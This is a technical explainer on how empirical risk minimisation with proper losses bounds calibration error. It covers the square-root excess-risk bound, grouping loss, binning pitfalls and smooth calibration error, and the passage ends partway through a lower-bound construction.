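# Calibration from empirical risk minimisation: how excess risk bounds calibration error, and when the guarantee reaches neural networks

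## What do calibration, proper losses and excess risk mean?

A probabilistic predictor is calibrated when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. The idea comes from meteorology, and people now also use it to check medical risk scores, image classifiers and language models when someone acts on the predicted probability itself.

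Most machine-learning models are not explicitly trained to be calibrated. Training picks the model with the lowest average loss on a set of labelled examples, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and any calibration is a by-product. Many practitioners expect this by-product. According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, logistic regression returns well calibrated predictions by default because it minimises the right kind of loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, cite that claim and show that it is false in general. True versions of the claim require conditions, and stating those conditions requires some definitions.

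### The prediction problem

Each case consists of an input $x$ (a patient's record, say) and a label $y$ that is either 0 or 1. Cases come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A predictor $f$ assigns every input a number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The number it ought to match is the true conditional probability,

$$f^*(x) = P(y = 1 \mid x),$$

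the share of positives among all cases with exactly that input. This need not be close to 0 or 1. If half of the patients with a certain record fall ill, no function of the record can improve on 1/2.

A loss function $\ell$ puts a cost on each prediction once the label is known. The average cost over the whole distribution is the population risk, $L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(x), y)$. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has the distribution. What a modeller can compute is the empirical risk, the average over a training sample of $n$ cases:

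$$\hat L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

ERM returns the model in a given class with the lowest $\hat L$. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call this "unconstrained" learning, meaning that the modeller adds no calibration or fairness requirement to the minimisation. The model class can still be as narrow as the modeller likes, for example linear models in three variables.

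The excess risk of $f$ is $L(f) - L(f^*)$. The subtraction matters because $L(f^*)$ is usually well above zero: for a fair coin, $f^*$ is 1/2 and its expected squared loss is 1/4, which no predictor can avoid. Excess risk has two sources, and the standard decomposition, which Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, also use, separates them. Writing $\mathcal{F}$ for the model class,

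$$L(f) - L(f^*) = \Big(L(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g)\Big) + \Big(\min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) - L(f^*)\Big).$$

The first bracket is estimation error, which comes from having only $n$ cases. The second is approximation error, which comes from the limits of the class, so more data does not reduce it.

The counterexample to the scikit-learn claim involves only approximation error. Half the cases have label 0 and an $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1; the other half have label 1 and an $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two ranges overlap, $f^*$ is exactly 1/2. Logistic regression fits a single S-shaped curve, so its predictions rise steadily through the overlap, and only half the cases it puts at 0.7 are positive. The constant prediction 1/2 belongs to the class and is perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so ERM does not select it, however large the sample.

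### Proper losses

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Suppose the label is 1 with probability $p$ and the prediction is $v$. For squared loss, $(y - v)^2$, the derivative of the expected loss is

$$\frac{d}{dv}\Big(p(1-v)^2 + (1-p)v^2\Big) = 2(v - p),$$

and for cross-entropy, the loss behind logistic regression and most neural classifiers, it is

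$$\frac{d}{dv}\Big(-p\log v - (1-p)\log(1-v)\Big) = \frac{v - p}{v(1-v)}.$$

Both are negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at $v = p$. Losses with this unique minimum are called strictly proper. Absolute loss, $|y - v|$, is not strictly proper. Its expected value is $p + v(1 - 2p)$, which is linear in $v$, so the best prediction is 0 when $p$ is below 1/2 and 1 when $p$ is above it.

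Because the calculation applies at every input separately, $f^*$ has the lowest population risk of all predictors under a proper loss. It is also calibrated, and the popular intuition comes from these two facts together. Real training never quite reaches $f^*$, and the excess risk is the difference between the population risk of the trained predictor $f$ and that of $f^*$. For squared loss, the excess risk equals $\mathbb{E}\,(f(x) - f^*(x))^2$, because the randomness of the label around $f^*$ adds the same amount to every predictor's risk. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) points out that for cross-entropy it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $f^*$ and $f$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

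### Calibration error, by hand

The calibration error of $f$ is the average gap between a prediction and the frequency of positives among all the cases that share it:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f(x) - P(y = 1 \mid f(x))\,\big|.$$

Most papers call it the expected calibration error, or ECE. Take fifty cases as the whole population, and a model with three distinct outputs:

| Prediction | Cases | Positives | Frequency | Gap |
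|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The ten cases at 0.8 should include eight positives but include six. The average gap, weighted by number of cases, is (10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0 + 20 × 0.1)/50 = 0.08.

If we discard the model and predict the base rate, 20/50 = 0.4, for all fifty cases, the calibration error is exactly zero, because 40% of the cases are positive. But these predictions are useless, because they don't distinguish any case from another. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) make the same point in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, where a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats is perfectly calibrated.

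The miscalibrated model has a lower squared loss than the base rate, 0.224 against 0.240. Kumar and colleagues cite an old decomposition that explains this. Mean squared loss is the mean squared calibration gap plus a "sharpness" term, which is the loss left after replacing each prediction with the frequency in its row. The two terms are 0.012 and 0.212 for the three-output model, and 0 and 0.240 for the constant. The sharpness term is also why a proper loss cannot itself serve as a measure of calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) object to using such scores this way in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, because a prediction of 1/2 for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but still has a squared loss of 1/4.

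### Two other things called calibration

The literature on ERM also uses "calibration" in two other senses, and a reader who doesn't notice the change in meaning will think a theorem proves more or less than it does.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) define "calibration error" as $\mathbb{E}\,(f(x) - f^*(x))^2$, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the true conditional probability. Ji and colleagues use the term in the same way. A clearer name is probability estimation error, because it compares $f$ with $f^*$ at each input. Calibration error in the usual sense compares each prediction with the average of $f^*$ over all inputs that receive it. Averaging can only reduce the squared error, so a small probability estimation error guarantees a small calibration error. The converse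 is false. Suppose half the pictures plainly show a dog and the other half a cat. Then $f^*$ is always 0 or 1, and the constant prediction 0.5 has a calibration error of 0 but a probability estimation error of 0.25.

"Classification calibration" is a property of a loss function and involves no particular model. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe study classifiers that output a real-valued score $s$ and predict the label $y$, now written −1 or +1, from the sign of $s$. Minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally intractable for many model classes, so practitioners minimise a surrogate loss $\varphi(ys)$ instead. If the label is positive with probability $p$, the expected surrogate loss is $p\varphi(s) + (1-p)\varphi(-s)$. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every $p$ other than 1/2, restricting $s$ to zero or the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable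 expected loss. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the error rate to approach its minimum whenever the surrogate risk does, for every distribution.

A convex surrogate is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. A loss equal to $e^{-2s}$ for negative scores and $e^{-s}$ for positive ones is strictly convex and decreasing, but it is not classification-calibrated because it has a kink at zero. For any $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the best score is exactly 0, which doesn't indicate which label is more likely.

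The hinge loss, $\max(1 - s, 0)$, which support vector machines minimise, is classification-calibrated. Its best score is +1 when $p > 1/2$ and −1 when $p < 1/2$. An input with a 51% chance of being positive therefore gets the same best score as one with a 99% chance, and no later step can recover the probabilities. AdaBoost's exponential loss, $e^{-s}$, is also classification-calibrated, but its best score is $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, from which one can solve for $p$. Classification calibration therefore guarantees the right decision but does not guarantee that the probability can be recovered. Strict properness guarantees both, because the expected loss rises as the prediction moves away from $p$, so a prediction on the wrong side of 1/2 always has a higher expected loss than $p$.

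For individual models the relations are similar. Wu and colleagues record the inequality

$$\text{excess error rate} \le 2\sqrt{\text{probability estimation error}},$$

so a model close to $f^*$ also classifies nearly as well as possible. Again the converse fails. If $f^*$ is 0.6 for every input, a model that always outputs 0.99 makes the best possible decisions, with a probability estimation error of 0.15 and a calibration error of 0.39. Agreement with frequencies, for its part, guarantees nothing about decisions, as the dogs and cats show: calling every picture a dog is wrong half the time.

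### What goes wrong with bins

In the table of fifty cases, many cases shared each prediction. A neural network's output varies continuously, so nearly every image in a test set gets a different value. We can't count the positives among the images predicted at, say, 0.8137, because there is no such group.

A tiny change in a predictor's outputs can also change its calibration error a lot. If no two inputs share an output, $f(x)$ determines $x$, and the calibration error becomes $\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f^*(x)|$. Making the outputs slightly different can therefore make calibration as demanding as matching $f^*$. Błasiok and colleagues show this with two equally likely inputs, $a$ with label 0 and $b$ with label 1. Predicting 1/2 for both is perfectly calibrated. Predicting $1/2 - \varepsilon$ for $a$ and $1/2 + \varepsilon$ for $b$ has a calibration error of $1/2 - \varepsilon$, however small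 $\varepsilon$ is, even though these predictions are slightly closer to the labels.

The usual remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins and compare the average prediction with the frequency of positives in each. With equal-width bins, the measured error in the two-input example depends on whether $B$ is odd or even. If $B$ is odd, both predictions fall in the middle bin and their errors cancel, so the measured error is 0. If $B$ is even, a bin boundary separates the predictions and the measured error is about 1/2.

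Kumar, Liang and Ma prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, because overestimates and underestimates within a bin offset each other. For any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one predictor on the unit interval, they construct a distribution on which the binned error is 0 and the true error (in their root-mean-square version) is at least 0.49. They also adjusted the confidence scores of a real neural network, VGG16, using 20,000 ImageNet photographs, then measured how well the scores matched the frequency of correct answers on 25,000 others. The measured error was about 0.02 with fifteen bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

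Sampling noise has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Even a perfectly calibrated model shows gaps in a finite sample, and squaring them prevents positive and negative gaps from cancelling. Kumar and colleagues put the resulting upward bias in the squared error at about $1/n$ per bin, or $B/n$ in all. An estimator from meteorology subtracts an estimate of this bias. If we treat the first row of the table as a sample, the squared gap is 0.04 and the estimated bias is 0.6 × 0.4/9 ≈ 0.027, which leaves about 0.013. With this correction, the number of cases needed for a reliable estimate grows with $\sqrt{B}$ instead of $B$. But an estimate that rises as the bins get finer can still reflect either hidden miscalibration or noise, and a published calibration error means little without the number of bins and the size of the test set.

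### Smooth calibration error

Błasiok and colleagues begin by asking what all these measurements should approximate. Their answer is the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor,

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \min_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|.$$

In the two-input example this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, as it surely should be. The distance never exceeds the calibration error, because replacing each prediction by its observed frequency gives a calibrated $g$ at distance exactly $\mathrm{CE}(f)$, and another calibrated predictor may be closer.

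Theorists mostly work with a quantity that is easier to handle, the smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008 under the name "weak calibration":

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big(w(f(x))\,(y - f(x))\big).$$

Here $w$ ranges over all functions of the prediction that stay between −1 and 1 and are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $|w(u) - w(v)| \le |u - v|$. The residual $y - f(x)$ is positive on average where the model predicts too low and negative where it predicts too high. Without the Lipschitz condition, the best $w$ would be +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, and the formula would give back the calibration error. The condition prevents $w$ from jumping between neighbouring predictions. In the two-input example, $w$ can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ between the two outputs, so the smooth calibration error is $\varepsilon(1/2 - \varepsilon)$,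 which shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$, as it should.

The smooth calibration error is on a different scale from the ordinary calibration error. For the table of fifty cases, the expectation is $0.04\,w(0.1) - 0.04\,w(0.8)$. The two values of $w$ can differ by at most 0.7, so the smooth calibration error is $0.04 \times 0.7 = 0.028$, while the ordinary calibration error is 0.08.

Two inequalities of Błasiok and colleagues tie it to the distance:

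$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{smCE}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{dCE}(f) \;\le\; 4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)}.$$

The smooth calibration error is therefore zero exactly when the distance is zero. However, the upper bound on the distance is weak at realistic values. A smooth calibration error of 0.01 guarantees only that the distance is below 0.57, and the error must fall to about 0.0001 before the bound drops below 0.06.

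Better constants may be possible, but no measure that uses only predictions and labels can avoid the square root. Suppose half of all cases get the prediction 0.45 and 55% of them are positive, while the other half get 0.55 and 45% are positive. If all inputs within each half are alike, the nearest calibrated predictor is the constant 1/2, at a distance of 0.05. Now suppose instead that one input in ten has a certain label, positive in the first half and negative in the second, and the rest are coin flips. Switching the inputs with certain labels to the other prediction makes the model perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Predictions and labels have the same distribution in both situations, so the smooth calibration error is 0.005 in both. In general, it stays within a factor of two of the smallest distance that the predictions and labels allow.

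When the frequency of positives varies smoothly with the prediction, a small smooth calibration error also implies a small ordinary one. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{smCE}(f)}$, with a constant that grows with how steeply the frequency changes with the prediction. Kumar, Liang and Ma object that nobody can verify this smoothness assumption in practice. Estimating the smooth calibration error doesn't require the assumption. On a sample of $n$ cases, it can be computed by solving a linear program with a number of variables proportional to $n$. The smooth calibration error is also directly linked to training, because it is small exactly when no smooth adjustment of the model's outputs would lower the squared loss by much.

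## Why does a small excess risk force a small calibration error?

Under squared loss, the excess risk of a predictor $f$ is its mean squared distance from $f^*$. Calibration error compares $f(x)$ only with the average of $f^*$ over the inputs that share that prediction, which is also their frequency of positives,

$$\bar f(x) = P(y = 1 \mid f(x)).$$

Averaging can only reduce the squared distance, and a short calculation shows by how much.

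### The proof for squared loss

Write the difference between $f$ and $f^*$ as two steps, $f - f^* = (f - \bar f) + (\bar f - f^*)$, and square it. The first step has the same value for all inputs that share a prediction. The second step averages to zero over those inputs, because $\bar f$ is the average of $f^*$ there. Their product therefore averages to zero too, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}(f - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f - \bar f)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)^2.$$

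The first term on the right is the calibration term, which is zero exactly when $f$ is calibrated. The second measures how much $f^*$ varies among inputs to which $f$ gives the same prediction. Some authors call it the refinement term, and Kull and Flach call it the grouping loss in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (2015).

Neither term can be negative, so the calibration term is at most the excess risk. But the calibration term averages squared gaps, while the calibration error averages absolute gaps. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Hence

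$$\mathrm{CE}(f) = \mathbb{E}|f - \bar f| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f - \bar f)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{L(f) - L(f^*)}.$$

An excess risk of 0.01 therefore allows a calibration error of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires an excess risk of at most 0.0001.

The bound holds for any score function, however the modeller obtained it, as Liu and colleagues point out. ERM matters only because it tends to produce a small excess risk, and how small depends on the sample size and the model class.

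The same bound holds for the other measures of miscalibration, since with unlimited data none of them exceeds $\mathrm{CE}(f)$. For the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor, the bound follows more directly, because $f^*$ is calibrated and so that distance is at most $\mathbb{E}|f - f^*|$.

The bound can be loose because it includes the grouping loss, which has no effect on calibration. In the previous section's table of fifty cases, the calibration error was 0.08. Suppose that ten of the twenty cases at 0.5 have a true probability of 0.8 and the other ten have 0.2, and that $f^*$ is constant within each of the other rows. The calibration term is still 0.012, and the grouping loss is (20 × 0.3²)/50 = 0.036, so the excess risk is 0.048 and the bound is about 0.22. The square root of the calibration term alone is 0.11, so the grouping loss accounts for most of the gap between the bound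 and the actual error.

The bound can hold with equality. If $f^*$ is 0.6 for every input and the model always predicts 0.5, the excess risk is 0.01 and the calibration error is its square root, 0.1.

### Cross-entropy and the curvature constant

For a loss other than squared loss, we need to know what a wrong probability costs. Let $d(v, p)$ be the extra expected loss from predicting $v$ when the true probability is $p$. A loss has curvature $c$ if

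$$d(v, p) \ge c\,(v - p)^2 \quad \text{for all } v \text{ and } p.$$

The excess risk is the average of $d(f(x), f^*(x))$, so it is at least $c\,\mathbb{E}(f - f^*)^2$. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged and gives

$$\mathrm{CE}(f) \le \sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L(f^*)}{c}}.$$

Squared loss has $c = 1$. For cross-entropy with natural logarithms, the derivative of the expected loss is $(v - p)/(v(1 - v))$. Since $v(1 - v)$ is at most 1/4, this derivative is at least $4|v - p|$ in size, and integrating from $p$ to $v$ gives $d(v, p) \ge 2(v - p)^2$. This is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes, which bounds the distance between two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. So $c = 2$, and with an excess cross-entropy of 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the calibration error is again at most 0.1. Wu and colleagues have the same constant in their bound, which limits the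 probability estimation error to half the excess logistic risk.

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits and every value is larger by a factor of $1/\ln 2$, so the constant becomes $c = 2/\ln 2 \approx 2.89$. The guarantee does not change, because the excess risk grows by the same factor (0.02 nats is about 0.029 bits). Lemma 2.2 of Liu and colleagues gives the constant for the logistic loss as $2/\log 2$ without naming a base. If that logarithm is natural, the constant is right for a loss in bits but too large for a loss in nats, the usual unit in machine-learning software. For example, a model that always predicts 0.5 when the truth is 0.6 has an excess risk of 0.0201 nats. With $c = 2$ the bound is 0.1003, just above the true error of 0.1, but with $c = 2.89$ it would be 0.084, which is below the true error.

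Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for probabilities around 1/2 and loose near 0 and 1. If a model always predicts 1% for an event whose true probability is 2%, its excess cross-entropy is 0.0039 nats. The bound allows a calibration error of 0.044, more than four times the actual 0.01. For rare events, such as most diseases in a screening programme, a given excess cross-entropy therefore implies a smaller calibration error than the bound suggests.

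The main theorem of Liu and colleagues, Theorem 2.3, has a larger constant:

$$\max\{\text{calibration gap},\ \text{sufficiency gap}\} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L(f^*)}{\kappa}},$$

where $\kappa$ plays the role of $c$. The theorem is about groups within a population, but if we treat the whole population as one group, the calibration gap is the ordinary calibration error. For an excess squared loss of 0.01, the factor 4 gives a limit of 0.4, which is hardly useful, against 0.1 from the direct argument. The two results do not conflict. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues prove the calibration part with a factor of 1, by the same use of Jensen's inequality. The 4 comes from the sufficiency gap, which is the average change in the frequency of positives at a given prediction once we also know the group. With only one group, this gap is zero and the factor 1 applies.

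### When is the square root the best possible exponent?

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the square-root bound cannot be improved to one proportional to the excess risk itself. For example, if $f^*$ is $1/2 + \delta$ everywhere and the model always predicts 1/2, the calibration error is $\delta$, while the excess risk is $\delta^2$ for squared loss and about $2\delta^2$ for cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues find the same exponent for group calibration when ERM fits the model to a random sample.

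To see what happens with other proper losses, it helps to break a loss into simpler pieces. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses a representation that goes back to Schervish (1989), in which a proper loss for two outcomes is a weighted mixture of elementary losses, one for each threshold $t$. Imagine someone who acts whenever the prediction exceeds $t$. A missed positive costs $1 - t$ and a false alarm costs $t$. If the mixture gives threshold $t$ the weight $w(t)$, then for $v$ above $p$

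$$d(v, p) = \int_p^v w(t)\,(t - p)\,dt,$$

and the case of $v$ below $p$ is symmetrical. Only thresholds between the prediction and the truth contribute, because only there does the error change the decision. Squared loss has $w(t) = 2$ everywhere, and cross-entropy has $w(t) = 1/(t(1 - t))$, which is smallest at 1/2, where it equals 4. The curvature constant $c$ is half the smallest weight.

The formula also shows why the square root is hard to improve. Where the weight is finite and roughly constant, a small error $\delta$ adds about $w\delta^2/2$ to the excess risk. A loss could penalise small errors more heavily by giving some thresholds infinite weight, but it can't do so everywhere and remain finite.

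Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, make this precise for any number of classes. They start from the lowest achievable expected loss as a function of the true probability $p$. For squared loss, this function is $p(1 - p)$. It is concave for every proper loss, so at the midpoint between two probabilities it lies on or above the average of its values at the two ends. Let $\omega(r)$ be the smallest such gap for probabilities at least $r$ apart. Bao and Takatsu prove that

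$$\omega(|v - p|) \le \tfrac12\, d(v, p).$$

For squared loss $\omega(r) = r^2/4$, so the inequality loses a constant but gets the exponent right.

A small excess loss forces the prediction towards the true probability if and only if the loss is strictly proper. The error rate from thresholding predictions at 1/2 is proper but not strictly proper. This is why the model in the previous section could predict 0.99 when the true probability was 0.6 and still make the best possible decisions.

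The second conclusion is that no bound of this kind can have an exponent above 1/2 if the loss has a positive curvature constant (Bao and Takatsu call such losses strongly proper), or if the ratio $\omega(r)/r^2$ is continuous for small $r$ and converges as $r$ goes to zero. The second condition covers unusual cases such as their example of a strictly proper loss whose lowest achievable value has a kink at 1/2, so that predictions on the wrong side of 1/2 incur extra loss. Even there, $\omega(r)$ is quadratic for small $r$. Their theorem concerns the distance between a prediction and the truth, but it carries over to calibration error because the two are equal when the predictor and $f^*$ are both constant.

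The exponent can, however, be worse than 1/2. Bao and Takatsu discuss the pseudo-spherical losses, a family in which some members are strictly proper but have $c = 0$. One member charges

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{q^2}{\big(q^3 + (1-q)^3\big)^{2/3}}\right)$$

when the model gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred. Its weight $w(t)$ falls to zero as $t$ approaches 0 or 1. If an event never happens and the model always predicts 0.1, the calibration error is 0.1 but the excess risk is only 0.00046. Near zero, the error shrinks like the cube root of the excess risk. Strict properness therefore guarantees calibration in the limit, and positive curvature is what guarantees the square-root rate. Squared loss and cross-entropy have both properties, so changing to a more exotic proper loss cannot improve the exponent.

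### A calibrated model can still have a large excess risk

A small calibration error does not force a small excess risk, because even a calibration error of zero puts no limit on the grouping loss, as the pictures of dogs and cats showed. Take a cancer-risk model that assigns 0.6 to a group of patients of whom 60% have cancer. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that everyone in one part of the group may have cancer, while only 20% of another part do. If the two parts are equally large, the calibration error on this group is zero and the excess squared loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

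A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and have the best possible accuracy, yet differ from $f^*$ at every input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct one that outputs only 0.2 or 0.7 and always falls on the same side of 1/2 as $f^*$. A doctor who treats anyone above 1/2 would make the same decisions with it as with $f^*$. A doctor who treats anyone above 0.8 would miss the patients whose true probability is that high, because the classifier never outputs more than 0.7.

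Every strictly proper loss has the same structure as squared loss, with $d$ in place of the squared distance:

$$L(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,d(f, \bar f)}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,d(\bar f, f^*)}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{L(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

For the fifty cases, the terms are as follows.

| | Squared loss | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.012 | 0.039 |
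| Grouping loss | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| Excess risk | 0.048 | 0.116 |
| Bound on calibration error | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Actual calibration error | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The decomposition comes from weather forecasting, and recent papers trace it to Sanders (1963). In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy derived a version in which the squared loss, which forecasters call the Brier score, equals the loss of always predicting the base rate, minus the "resolution" (the spread of the observed frequencies around the base rate), plus the "reliability" (the calibration term). For the fifty cases this gives 0.240 − 0.028 + 0.012 = 0.224. The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg extended the idea to all proper losses for binary outcomes in the early 1980s. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it to any finite number of outcomes.

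None of these versions separates the grouping loss from the irreducible loss. "Refinement" in this older sense is the sum of the two (0.036 + 0.176 = 0.212 for the fifty cases), which the previous section called "sharpness". Kull and Flach separated the two losses in 2015. They also split the calibration term into an adjustment loss, which a simple correction of the outputs removes, and a remainder.

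Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss. Bröcker proves that $\bar f$ has the lowest expected loss of all forecasts that depend on the input only through $f(x)$. In the fifty cases, changing the outputs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 removes the calibration term of 0.012 but leaves the grouping loss at 0.036. Lowering the grouping loss requires distinguishing the two kinds of case at 0.5. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that, for every proper loss, splitting bins into smaller ones never raises the refinement score.

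*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends judging forecasters by the Brier score instead of the calibration score. A forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, so a small score is no evidence of expertise. The Brier score also includes a refinement term, which measures how well the forecaster sorts the cases.

### What can data tell us about the excess risk?

To use the bound, a modeller needs a value for $L(f) - L(f^*)$. A test set gives a good estimate of $L(f)$, but $L(f^*)$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities are optimal if the outcomes are so random that no model could do better, but poor if the outcomes are almost fully predictable. For squared loss, the bound on the calibration error is close to 0 in the first case and about 0.39 in the second. Liu and colleagues also note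 that experimental data cannot in general determine the excess risk, so in their experiments they varied the number of training examples and the model class instead.

The unavoidable squared loss, $L(f^*)$, is hard to estimate because most datasets contain each input only once, and a single label cannot show whether its input had a true probability of 1 or of 0.7. Repeated labels make the estimate possible if they are independent. Two independent labels for the same input disagree with probability $2f^*(1 - f^*)$, which is twice the unavoidable squared loss at that input. If two such labels disagree on 20% of inputs, then $L(f^*)$ is 0.10, and a model with a squared loss of 0.11 has a calibration error of at most 0.1. In practice, repeated labels may not be independent, because two doctors who read the same scan may make the same mistakes.

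The bound also lets us use a measured calibration error to put a lower bound on the excess risk. A calibration error of 0.1 proves that the squared loss is at least 0.01 above the best possible, whatever $f^*$ is. A lower bound on the grouping loss would raise this figure, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a way to estimate such a bound.

Their method sorts the test cases into bins by predicted score. Within each bin, it fits a decision tree on half of the data to divide the cases into regions, using the features in the network's second-to-last layer. It then uses the other half to estimate the frequency of positives in each region. If a bin at 0.7 splits into two equal regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss within that bin is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be larger, because $f^*$ can also vary inside a region.

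Chance differences between small regions inflate the raw estimate, and so does binning together cases that the model scored differently. The method subtracts an estimate of each effect. In simulations with a known $f^*$, the corrected estimate was close to the true grouping loss when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected one was much too high.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to fifteen image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs. With so many classes, they considered only whether the top prediction was correct. Most of the networks had a substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Recalibration made one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, look well calibrated overall, but it remained strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others.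 The networks had little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet-1K validation images. BART, a language model that they trained to recognise five question topics from Yahoo Answers, also had a grouping loss on five new topics but not on the five it was trained on.

The results on familiar data are more relevant here because the theorems compare $f$ and $f^*$ on a single distribution. These results are encouraging but weak evidence of a small excess risk, because the method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss. If the tree doesn't capture the relevant differences, the bound will be near zero even when the grouping loss is large.

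Refinement in the older sense is easier to measure, because it depends only on predictions and labels. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) says it measures how well a model separates the classes, regardless of over- or underconfidence, and notes that it is as hard to estimate as calibration error. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains that this is because refinement and the calibration term add up to the risk. A simple average estimates the risk well, so subtracting an estimate of either term from it gives an estimate of the other. But refinement combines the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, and the bound requires separating them.

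## How much calibration error remains after training on a finite sample?

To apply the square-root bound to ERM, we need to know how small an excess risk ERM achieves. Suppose that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, the trained model $\hat f$ has a population risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best in its class $\mathcal{F}$. Corollary 2.4 of Liu and colleagues then bounds its calibration error. For the population as a whole, where their factor of 4 is unnecessary, the bound is

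$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat f) \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}\Big(\varepsilon + \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) - L(f^*)\Big)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the estimation error, which goes to zero for a fixed class as the sample grows, and the rest is the approximation error. A richer class can reduce the approximation error, but it usually has more parameters to estimate, so $\varepsilon$ rises.

Logistic regression with $d$ weights illustrates how large the bound is. We assume that the model is well specified, meaning that $f^*$ belongs to the class, so the approximation error is zero. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) restates the classical result that, for fixed $d$, the excess risk multiplied by $2n$ approaches a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom as $n$ grows. This distribution has mean $d$, so the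 average excess risk is about $d/(2n)$ nats. With $c = 2$ for cross-entropy, the bound becomes $\tfrac12\sqrt{d/n}$. The table gives its value for $d = 100$, both with no approximation error and with an illustrative error of 0.005 nats.

| Sample size | Estimation error (nats) | Bound, well specified | Bound with 0.005 nats of approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
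| 20,000 | 0.0025 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 200,000 | 0.00025 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the well-specified case, a hundred times more data makes the bound ten times smaller. With approximation error, the bound never falls below 0.05.

The figure $d/(2n)$ is a large-sample limit, and it needs more samples to apply when the signal is strong, meaning that the true weight vector is long and most labels are nearly certain. Chardon and colleagues review earlier finite-sample guarantees, which are also of order $d/n$ but are multiplied by a factor that grows with the length $B$ of the true weight vector, exponentially in one case and as $B^3$ in another.

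### A lower bound for calibration within groups

Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.7 that, for calibration within groups, no learner is guaranteed an error well below the square root of the excess risk. They construct a problem in which ERM has an excess squared loss of order $1/n$, while every learner that picks a model from the same class has, with constant probability, a group calibration error of order at least $1/\sqrt n$.

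In this construction, the inputs are spread evenly around the unit circle. The true probability is $f^*(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\langle\theta, x\rangle$ for an unknown unit vector $\theta$, so it ranges from 1/4 at $-\theta$ to 3/4 at $\theta$. The model class contains all functions of this form, with any vector in place of $\theta$. A line through the centre divides the population into two groups by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, where $w$ is a randomly chosen direction.

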